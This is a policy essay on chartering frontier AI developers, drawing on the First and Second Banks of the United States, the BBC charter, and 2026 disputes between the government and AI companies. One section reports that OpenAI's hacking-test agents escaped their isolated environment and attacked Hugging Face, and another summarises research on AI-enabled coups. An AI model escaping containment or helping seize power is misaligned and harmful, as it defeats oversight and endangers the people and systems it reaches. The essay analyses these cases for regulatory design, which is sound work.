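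By Carpenter and Moss's test, the accusations of capture are so far only predictions, because although developers plainly lobby, no federal licensing rule exists that could have moved away from the public interest. The test also applies to companies that oppose regulation. A White House draft order for a public-private AI regulator stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If their objections defeated a rule the public needed, that would also be a form of capture. AI companies disagree about what they want, so Stigler's theory, which works best when an industry agrees, fits them less well.

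### Self-regulation since September 2026

With the order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to create a standards body without government oversight, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that its enforcement powers were undecided. The working group did not expect the body to cover Meta or many open-source developers at first, though those developers might later have to meet standards their competitors had written.

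Unlike FINRA, the proposed authority would have no federal agency above it that could overrule its decisions.

By October the industry was building what *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes as a national self-governing structure, which includes the companies' plans to share their wealth as well as their safety commitments. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and OpenAI's Sam Altman floated giving the government a 5% stake. Such gifts could win a company political allies, as TVA's farm programme did, so regulators should not take them as evidence of safety.

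The government has not withdrawn completely. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, the White House said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". On December 3, officials agreed on deadlines with the companies that had signed the September accord. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and adopt minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January deadline. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they won't be able to judge the quality of the audit unless someone publishes it.

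### Design choices and the evidence for each

- Funding: charge developers a compulsory fee that they cannot negotiate, and pay for writing the standards with public money. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares evaluators paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the companies whose securities they rated. It would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for the definition of "safe". The Office of Thrift Supervision's dependence on fees from banks that could leave is further evidence.

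- Staffing: hire enough technical staff before testing becomes compulsory, and pay them outside the normal civil-service scale. OpenAI's blueprint supports special hiring powers and temporary government postings for industry researchers. The Next Web reports that enforcement of the European Union's AI Act rests on a team of 36. The case for expertise is strong, but there is little evidence on how many examiners a frontier developer needs.

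- Revolving-door limits: bar examiners for a year or two from joining a developer they have examined, and have a second team review their last decisions. The evidence is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps to advertise their skill. The study of bank examiners also found no sign that hopes of a job made them lenient. A long ban could deter the researchers an AI agency most needs.

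- Public intervenors: fund an independent office to challenge developers' evidence and appeal weak decisions. Stephen Littlechild, the designer of Britain's price caps, found that settlements negotiated by Florida's public advocate produced most of the state's utility rate cuts between 1976 and 2002. An AI advocate would need engineers and access to confidential test results. Khan adds that public comment on new rules makes quiet influence harder. Lower bills are easier to measure than prevented accidents, so the evidence for safety is indirect.

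- Entry rules: let the regulator refuse a charter only because the applicant has failed a stated safety requirement, never because existing developers would lose customers. Set a deadline for decisions and give competitors no right to object on commercial grounds. The evidence is strongest for this choice, from the CAB's 79 unsuccessful applicants and from the growth in trucking once objectors had to prove harm. Missing the deadline should send the case to a court instead of approving the model automatically, because an unsafe AI model can hurt many more people than an unnecessary trucking company.

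## Setting the charter's length, renewal and revocation, with the first two Banks of the United States

A charter law has to set when a company's permission ends, as well as which companies may enter the business. Without an expiry date, a charter lasts until someone gathers the votes or the evidence to end it. An expiry date makes the company persuade officials to renew the charter, and gives them a regular occasion to review its conduct and rewrite its terms. But it also gives politicians a chance to demand favours, and the company a reason to buy support. If a developer is worth $800 billion and would be worth nothing without its charter, raising its chance of renewal by one percentage point is worth $8 billion to its shareholders, compared with the roughly $4.4 billion spent on all federal lobbying in 2024.

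Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and another in 1816, each for 20 years, and neither won renewal.

### The First Bank, 1791–1811

Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, designed the Bank of the United States to lend to the government, hold its money and move it around the country. The bank had an exclusive charter, and the government subscribed a fifth of its $10 million capital, according to Peterson's *Bank of the United States Acts*. James Madison, then in the House, thought a 20-year charter too long for an untried institution, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The First Bank of the United States*. Thomas Jefferson argued that Congress had no power to create corporations. The House passed the bill 39 to 20.

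The Bank asked for renewal in 1808, three years early. By 1811 Madison was president and favoured renewal because the Bank had worked well. But the country had more than 100 banks by then, up from three in 1789. The Bank disciplined those that lent too much by refusing their notes, and they lobbied against it, as ABA Banking Journal recounts. Opponents also objected that foreigners owned most of the shares, although foreign shareholders could not vote. In January 1811 the House shelved the renewal bill by 65 votes to 64. The Senate tied 17 to 17 the next month, and Vice President George Clinton, a longtime opponent of federal power, cast the deciding vote against it.

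The charter's expiry date forced Congress to review the Bank, but the outcome depended more on the Bank's rivals and on long-held constitutional beliefs than on the Bank's conduct. If OpenAI held a charter that Congress had to renew, Meta and xAI would have the same chance to lobby against it.

The United States went to war with Britain in 1812 without its main lender, the first Bank of the United States. The number of state banks more than doubled by 1816, and in 1814 most banks outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for coin. It is hard to say how much of this the Bank could have prevented. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Second Bank of the United States* reports that imports fell from $53 million in 1811 to $13 million during the war, which reduced the government's income from customs duties. Its finances would therefore have suffered even with the Bank. Congress still thought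 the experience bad enough to charter a second bank, and Madison signed the bill.

### Jackson's veto of the Second Bank

The Second Bank had $35 million of capital and was probably the largest company in the country. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Monster of Chestnut Street* reports that most scholars credit the bank, under its president Nicholas Biddle, with stability and growth in the 1820s and early 1830s.

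President Andrew Jackson distrusted the Bank and began questioning its charter in 1829. Biddle hesitated to apply for renewal before the 1832 election, but Senator Henry Clay, who was running against Jackson, wanted the issue for his campaign. Clay's allies expected that Jackson would not risk losing votes in Pennsylvania, where the Bank had its headquarters, by vetoing a renewal bill. Biddle applied in January 1832, four years before the charter expired. The bill passed the Senate 28–20 and the House 107–85, and Jackson vetoed it on July 10.

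Jackson's veto message called the Bank unconstitutional, although the Supreme Court had upheld it in *McCulloch v. Maryland*. He objected to its foreign shareholders and to a law that made rich people richer. He also argued that the bill would sell a monopoly worth $17 million for only $3 million, payable over 15 years. His estimate is open to question, but whenever renewing a charter raises a company's share price, the government has given its shareholders something of value. The Senate failed to override the veto, and Jackson easily won re-election.

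### Federal deposits, loans to politicians and the credit squeeze

The 1816 charter could be revoked. If Congress or the president believed that the Bank had broken the charter's terms, either could have a federal court in Pennsylvania decide whether the Bank should forfeit it, with a jury to settle disputed facts. Jackson never used this procedure. Instead he attacked the Bank's business by ending the Treasury's deposits, which made up about half of the Bank's total deposits.

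The charter let the Treasury secretary remove federal deposits from the Bank but required him to explain his reasons to Congress. When Secretary William Duane refused to remove them, Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who began sending federal money to selected state banks in October 1833. A president could similarly move federal contracts from Anthropic to a competitor without meeting any of the conditions for revoking Anthropic's charter.

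The Bank spent heavily on its own defence. It paid to print and distribute favourable speeches and articles, and lent about $50,000 to the owners of a New York newspaper that had switched from opposing the Bank to supporting it. Dozens of members of Congress borrowed from it. Some of those loans were ordinary business, since the Bank was the country's largest lender and its opponents borrowed too. Senator Daniel Webster's conduct is harder to excuse. In December 1833, as the Senate took up the removal of the deposits, he wrote to Biddle that his retainer had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual". He was voting on the Bank's future when he wrote, though the retainer was partly for legal work, since he had represented the Bank in court.

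Biddle then cut the Bank's lending by about $9 million, or a seventh, in the six months from August 1833. The loss of federal deposits justified part of the cut, but in January 1834 he wrote to a colleague that "nothing but the evidence of suffering" would move Congress. Businesses failed, and merchants who had supported the Bank pressed him to relent. The Senate censured Jackson in March and later rejected Taney, the first cabinet nominee Congress had blocked, according to American Battlefield Trust's *National Banks*. The House sided with Jackson and voted 134–82 against renewing the charter.

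A developer whose charter is close to expiring could apply similar pressure by withdrawing its models from hospitals or government offices and blaming the regulator. To guard against this, a charter could require the developer to give notice and a safety or commercial reason for any large cut in service while a renewal is pending. Safety has to be an accepted reason because a developer must stay free to withdraw a model it finds dangerous.

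### What economic historians say about losing the Second Bank

The second Bank's federal charter expired in 1836, and a financial panic followed in 1837. Bray Hammond, in *Banks and Politics in America* (1957), gave the traditional explanation that without the Bank's discipline, state banks lent recklessly and fed a speculative boom. Peter Temin disputed this in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969). He found that banks' coin reserves had not fallen much relative to their notes and deposits, and that the money supply grew mainly because more silver came in from Mexico and less went out to China. He thought tighter credit in Britain did much to end the boom.

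More recent work again attributes part of the panic to American policy. Peter Rousseau argued in 2002 that two federal measures of 1836 drained coin from New York's banks just before the panic. One moved the government's surplus money between states, and the other made most buyers of public land pay in gold or silver. Neither measure followed automatically from the veto, although a national bank might have moved the money with less disruption.

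The historians therefore agree more about the Bank's usefulness than about the harm from closing it. Anyone deciding whether to renew an AI developer's charter would face at least as much uncertainty, which is a reason to base the decision on the company's compliance rather than on forecasts of what the economy would lose.

### The BBC's charter review

The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) still works under a charter that expires. The monarch grants it on ministers' advice, usually for about ten years. The current charter runs for 11 years, partly to keep its renewal away from a general election, and ends on December 31, 2027. If ministers did not replace it by then, the BBC would cease to exist.

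Renewal gives ministers leverage over a chartered body's finances. In 2015, about 18 months before its previous charter expired, the BBC agreed to take over from the government the cost of free television licences for people over 75. The BBC later ended free licences for most people in that group.

Nandy (2026), in *Culture Secretary speech at Society of Editors conference 2026*, proposed in March to end the risk that the BBC disappears because of a missed deadline. She told the House of Commons in April that each government could still renegotiate the BBC's funding and terms, according to Westminster Brief. Her offer to remove the threat of expiry also became a way to influence the broadcaster, because she attached conditions to it. C21Media's *BBC must step up if it wants a permanent Royal Charter* reports that she first wanted better accountability, higher editorial standards and less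 centralised commissioning.

The Media Reform Coalition doubts that a permanent charter would make the BBC independent (*A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control*, 2026). Ministers would still negotiate its funding, and under the current charter the government runs the appointment process for five of the ten non-executive board members, including the chair. In October, a Commons committee called for an end to political appointments to the board (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). The Liberal Democrats propose a permanent charter that Parliament could overturn only by a two-thirds vote (*Lib Dems call for permanent BBC charter*, 2026), but a later Parliament could probably repeal that requirement by a simple majority.

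O'Grady reported in October, in *BBC licence fee could extend to streaming services under ‘YouTube tax’*, that the government planned to publish its proposals for the next BBC charter before Christmas. At the start of December, ministers still said they had made no decision on funding.

### Fixed or indefinite terms

Congress has already moved away from expiry dates for bank charters. The Federal Reserve began with a 20-year charter, which Congress extended indefinitely in 1927, according to the Richmond Fed. The same law removed the time limit on national banks' charters.

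An indefinite charter is still vulnerable to politics. Econlib's *Bank Controversies* recounts that Pennsylvania repealed the Bank of North America's charter in 1785, after party control of the legislature changed, and restored it two years later, after control changed again. But opponents have to pass a law to repeal an indefinite charter, while they can end an expiring one by blocking its renewal. That difference was decisive in 1811, when Congress did not renew the charter of the first Bank of the United States.

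Jayapal's ten-year term is too long to wait for a safety review, because developers may replace their models several times in a year. A charter written in 2016 would have had no provisions on chatbots. The term is also too short for some investments. A lender that financed a $10 billion data centre over 15 years, with equal repayments of principal each year, would still be owed $3.3 billion when a ten-year charter expired. It would charge more for that risk, or lend only to developers with good political connections.

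A drafter can separate the two functions by letting the charter last indefinitely while the regulator reviews each developer's safety conditions every two years and changes them when the evidence requires. The developer would have to keep meeting current standards, but officials could not close it by failing to renew its charter. The drawback is that a developer nobody would charter today might keep its charter because the regulator could not prove a violation. Supporters of fixed terms can fairly say that renewal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has most of the information. The two-year review could do the same by requiring the developer to show that it meets each condition.

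### Who renews, and what happens if nobody decides

If Congress prefers fixed terms, an agency should handle renewals. The House, the Senate and the president could each demand something in return for supporting a renewal bill, and the Second Bank failed to win renewal even with the support of two of the three. An agency answerable to the president could also demand favours, but a court could review its decisions. Charters should expire in odd-numbered years, when there is no regular federal election, and different developers' charters should expire at different times.

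The statute must also say what happens if the agency misses the date. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal licence for continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides, as long as the holder applied for renewal in time. Under this rule, the Indian Point 2 nuclear reactor near New York City ran for almost five years after its original licence period ended in 2013, while regulators reviewed its application.

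| If there is no decision by the expiry date | Who gains from delay | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The charter lapses | Rivals, and officials seeking concessions | A safe developer has to close |
| The charter continues unchanged | The developer | An unsafe developer keeps expanding |
| The charter continues, but the developer may not train a more powerful model | Rivals, to some extent | A slow agency holds back a safe developer |

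The last rule fits AI best because new models create most of the new risk, while existing customers depend on old models. After six months, the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

### Penalties before revocation

Under the framework from the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, companies that do not comply "get shut down". If closure were the only serious penalty, a regulator would rarely use it for a late report or a badly run test, and companies would learn to ignore the rules on reporting and testing.

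Bank regulators can cap a bank's growth, a useful penalty that is harsher than a fine but milder than closure. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, after the bank's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap lasted until June 2025 and hurt shareholders, who lost years of growth, but customers kept their accounts. An AI regulator could similarly bar OpenAI from training any model larger than its last approved one until the company fixed its security.

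If that failed, the regulator could remove the responsible executives, then withdraw permission to train while letting the company keep selling models that examiners considered safe. Full revocation would come last, except after a deliberate and very dangerous violation. The 1946 act is also a model for this exception, since it requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts to revoke a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

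### Staff, customers and model weights after revocation

When the First Bank closed, the merchant Stephen Girard bought its Philadelphia building and opened his own bank there in 1812 with its former cashier and many of its customers. The Second Bank itself stayed in business after Congress ended its federal privileges. Biddle obtained a charter from Pennsylvania in 1836, and the bank continued under almost the same name until it failed in 1841.

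An AI company could try the same manoeuvre by moving its weights to a new company with the same managers. Any limit on who may buy a bankrupt developer's weights should therefore cover every transfer, including this kind. The law should also bar transfers abroad without the regulator's consent. A receiver could take custody of the weights in the meantime, as when a bank fails.

Most employees should be free to join other developers, because they did nothing wrong and the remaining companies would need people who understood the withdrawn models. Only those responsible for the violation should be banned. But researchers would take their knowledge with them, so closing a company for developing a dangerous training method would not eliminate the method. Examiners would need to check whether the researchers' new employers were using it.

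When a developer's charter ends, its customers need time to move to another developer's model. The Second Bank's charter gave the bank two years after expiry to settle its affairs. An AI statute might give customers 90 days, or less if the model they are using is itself dangerous.

### Would the government close a very large developer?

Banking suggests that the government would try to avoid revoking a developer's charter. Since 1992 federal law has required the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to begin proceedings to end a national bank's charter if the bank is convicted of money laundering. In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its American bank. It paid $1.9 billion under an agreement that avoided a conviction, partly because officials feared the effect on the financial system. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to a conspiracy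 that included money laundering, but prosecutors used a general conspiracy charge that did not trigger the 1992 law. It paid about $3 billion, accepted a cap on its American assets and kept its charter. Because the law makes closure proceedings automatic after a money laundering conviction, prosecutors in effect decide whether to start them when they choose the charge.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows why officials hesitate to revoke a charter. A jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation of the energy company Enron, and it gave up auditing public companies. It had about 28,000 employees in the United States, many of whom moved to rival firms along with their clients. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A developer should therefore be able to appeal before revocation becomes final, but any dangerous model should stay switched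 off during the appeal.

Jackson destroyed the Second Bank because he wanted it gone and state banks were ready to take over its business. A threat to end an AI developer's charter would be most credible if its customers had alternatives or the president disliked the company. It would be least credible against a sole supplier to the armed forces, however unsafe its models. A threat to withdraw only that company's permission to train would be more credible, since the armed forces could keep using the models they already had.

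## Testing whether a chartered developer would be safer or only more politically controlled

A president who can end a developer's charter can threaten to do so to stop dangerous work or to punish a critic. Supporters of charters expect officials to use this power mainly for safety, while opponents expect them to use it mainly for politics. The federal government put heavy pressure on AI companies in 2026 without any charter law, which provides some evidence about both expectations.

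### The claims on each side

Supporters argue that a charter would let officials see what happens inside a laboratory without being invited, and stop a model before it hurts anyone. They also say it would remove the commercial reason to race, but this claim is weaker. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had to run the same six-week test, none would lose customers to the others by running it. But they would still have a reason to race, because the first to finish a better model would win customers.

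Critics worry that whoever held office would gain control over a technology that can be used for surveillance, persuasion and warfare, and might use it against opponents. They also worry that officials who knew little about AI safety might stop safe models and approve dangerous ones. Hiring technical staff would help with the second problem but not the first. After *Slaughter*, the president would probably control any agency with power to stop a model, and a skilled agency under a vindictive president could do more harm than an incompetent one.

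### Which tools would have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents, some of which ran on an unreleased model, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to OpenAI's August report, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part.

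A requirement for approval before release would not have applied, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. It might have led to more tests like this one, since a company that needs approval has to find out what its model can do. Jayapal's framework would use isolated government facilities to test high-risk systems, but a developer would normally have run its own tests long before then. A rule about where and how companies may test their models' hacking skills would have been more useful.

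Resident examiners would have had the best chance of preventing the attack. Before the test began, they could have asked how OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, then tested that isolation by trying to send a message out. They would have needed the power to postpone the test, because examiners at Silicon Valley Bank found serious problems but could not get managers to fix them in time. July 11 was a Saturday, so examiners who kept office hours would have needed automatic alerts from OpenAI's systems.

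Developers can report an incident only after someone notices it. If OpenAI had been required to report within a day of discovery, its report would have arrived a week after the attack ended. Reports can still help other developers find the same weakness in their own test environments. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed in October that developers report any loss of control over autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

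Profit limits would not have helped, because the test earned no revenue. A separate safety budget might have paid for better isolation, but only if someone had known the isolation was weak.

The threat of revocation might have made OpenAI more careful in general. But OpenAI already had good reasons not to attack another company, and a penalty cannot deter an accident that managers do not expect. The threat could also discourage disclosure, because a company that might lose its charter would be tempted to describe an escape as a minor technical fault.

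Examiners and rules for internal tests are the tools most likely to have helped, and neither requires a charter. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would create both by ordinary statute. It would cover models that a developer uses only internally, and an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt a special examination. The attack is therefore a stronger argument for giving officials access to laboratories than for giving them power over a company's existence.

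### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

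That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was implying that Anthropic endangered national security while also implying that national security depended on it.

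President Trump announced the ban in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

Trump and Hegseth made the decision personally. Hegseth's January memo set a written rule for contracts, but the government's only written explanation for treating Anthropic as a security risk was a four-page memo. Officials produced it after two of the three actions it defended. They relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after the Pentagon installed it, but later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Their remaining argument was that they could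 not trust a company that criticised them in the press. This supports the critics' worries about both the government's competence and its motives.

Two courts have ruled on different parts of the ban. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no hearing beforehand, and misused a procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

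On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that it relied on a 2018 law covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's speech, since it had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy.

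Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gives the best case for the Pentagon. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that military planners face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The planners had some reason for concern, because in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, however, and Judge Lin found no sign that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

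The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why civilian agencies had to stop too or why a contractor could not use Claude for unrelated work. Fear of sabotage does not explain these wider penalties either, because the Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". The penalties look more like a way to win the negotiation and make an example of the company.

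Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

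Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The appeals court noted that investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion after the ban, 4,500 times the value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic told the court that cancellations by other customers might cost it billions of dollars, but even those losses would not have put it out of business. If Hegseth had been able to threaten its charter, the company's survival would have been at stake.

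A charter law should therefore state that a developer commits no violation by openly limiting how customers, including the government, may use its models. It should also avoid words as broad as "manipulate". National Law Review warns that the ruling could cover a software supplier merely because it can install updates or cut off customers who do not pay. The same wording in a charter could prohibit training a model to refuse to help design a pathogen.

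### The June limits on Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6

The government also limited model releases in 2026, though its reasons are less clear. In June the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI calls this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". It does not name the officials who decided or the legal power they used, and its later blueprint calls the government's criteria for preventing releases "unspecified".

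Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed the same month, the government's review of new models was voluntary, so a developer that relied on the order would have expected that it could refuse.

Safety is the more likely reason for limiting these models at all. Anthropic itself had kept Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after Anthropic's announcement among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. The limits also applied to OpenAI, which had no part in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

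Politics could still have affected how officials treated each company. They restricted Anthropic, whose products Trump had banned four months earlier, but only made a request to OpenAI. Differences between the models might justify the different treatment, but outsiders cannot check without knowing the criteria. Judge Lin noted in August that the government was discussing its own use of Mythos in several sensitive areas. Keeping a hacking tool from the public while using it for defence can be sensible, but it also gives the government an ability that its critics lack.

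ARI's blueprint would replace such informal limits with emergency orders that only senior officials in named offices could issue. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under these rules, a judge would have started reviewing the reasons for restricting Mythos within days. However, judges know less about AI than the testers do, so they might defer to the testers or lift a justified order.

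### Concentrated power in government and in companies

A more general objection is that central control of AI makes abuse of power easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains how. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that could replace those people would remove that obstacle, especially if the systems obeyed one leader.

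A single chartering authority could make developers easier to control politically. Today, a president who wanted every chatbot to report political opponents would have to persuade or force several companies, and at least one might refuse or tell the public. If he controlled their charters, he could threaten them all at once. The First Amendment limits the conditions the government can attach to a charter, but a company might comply before a court ruled.

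Supporters of charters reply that a few executives are no more accountable than officials. Voters cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, or Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed in 2023 and then had to take back. According to ARI, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years.

A company's refusal protects the public only if its rivals refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If Congress wrote a ban on mass surveillance of Americans into every charter, the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by changing suppliers.

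Presidents could still influence company decisions without charters. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 during a scandal over his links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members directly, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump had no legal power over that appointment, but a charter law that let the regulator approve executives would give a president a formal way to influence such decisions.

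Control would also pass between parties. Democrats will run both chambers of Congress from January, and some have promised to investigate AI companies and Elon Musk. If Jayapal's framework were law, congressional Democrats would vote on the charter of Musk's xAI while Trump's appointees supervised Anthropic. Each party would have power over a company the other wanted to protect, which might restrain both or lead them to trade favours.

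Government abuse could be worse than corporate abuse because governments also have police, prosecutors and armies. That is a good reason to limit officials' discretion, but not to leave executives' discretion untouched. A charter could limit both groups by banning a short list of acts, whether by companies or their government customers. If it instead required companies to serve "the public interest" as defined by an official, it would mostly move power from executives to the president.

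### Foreign competition and relocation

Opponents of strict rules argue that China would overtake the United States while American developers waited for permission. That risk depends on which activities the rules stop. If the rules required approval only before release, OpenAI could keep training its next model while officials tested the last one, so it would mainly lose some sales.

A ban on training would cause a much longer delay. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would halt work on most systems above 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department's jobs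 unfilled, or end it sooner by filling them with people who opposed the rules.

Chip policy helps show how seriously officials take Chinese competition. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Shipping that many chips might help Chinese developers more than a few weeks of safety testing would hurt American ones. An official who opposes safety tests because of Chinese competition but supports those sales needs to explain why the same concern doesn't rule them out.

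Developers might also threaten to leave. Reincorporating abroad would achieve little if the law covered everyone who trained or sold models in the United States. Such coverage could avoid the problem Ohio had when Standard Oil reorganised in New Jersey. Moving training to a foreign data centre is a more realistic threat, because a developer could do it without moving most of its staff.

The government also has some power over relocation because it controls exports of advanced chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. Congress could likewise restrict chip exports for an American developer's foreign data centres to those that meet the charter's safety conditions. But a country that already had enough chips could ignore those conditions. Using charters politically would make relocation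 more attractive, because investors would pay for a second base that no president could close.

Neither testing nor export controls would stop an accident in China from affecting Americans. Cantwell therefore also proposes a secure channel with China for reporting serious AI incidents, modelled on the Cold War hotline with Moscow. The channel would work under any domestic system, including one without charters.

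### Signs of safety control and political control

The table lists questions to ask about any federal action against a developer and applies them to the two cases from 2026.

| Question | Answer that suggests safety | Pentagon and Anthropic | June limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials publish the standard first? | Yes | For the contract term, but not for the wider penalties | No, according to ARI |
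| Did the evidence come before the decision? | Yes, in dated test results | No, the memo came after two of the three actions | Unclear |
| Did similar companies get similar treatment? | Yes | The contract term applied to all suppliers, but the penalties hit Anthropic | Partly, since officials restricted one developer and made a request to the other |
| Did the action match the danger? | Yes, it covered only the risky model or use | No, it reached contractors' unrelated business | Mostly, since it covered particular models |
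| What would end it? | A fix that testers can confirm | Acceptance of "all lawful uses" | Unclear |

No single answer is conclusive, because an honest official may have to act in an emergency before writing up the evidence, and a dishonest one can write careful reasons afterwards. The last question, about what the developer must do to end a suspension, is often the most revealing. Safety is probably the reason for the suspension if repairing security is enough to end it, but probably a pretext if the developer has to dismiss a critic, praise an official or change a chatbot's political answers.

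Another test is how a regulator treats the president's allies over several years. If a regulator appointed by Trump suspended an unsafe xAI model and approved a safe one from Anthropic, that would be better evidence of independence than any promise in its founding statute. If it suspended only the models of companies that had criticised the president, outsiders would need to see the test results before believing that safety was the reason.
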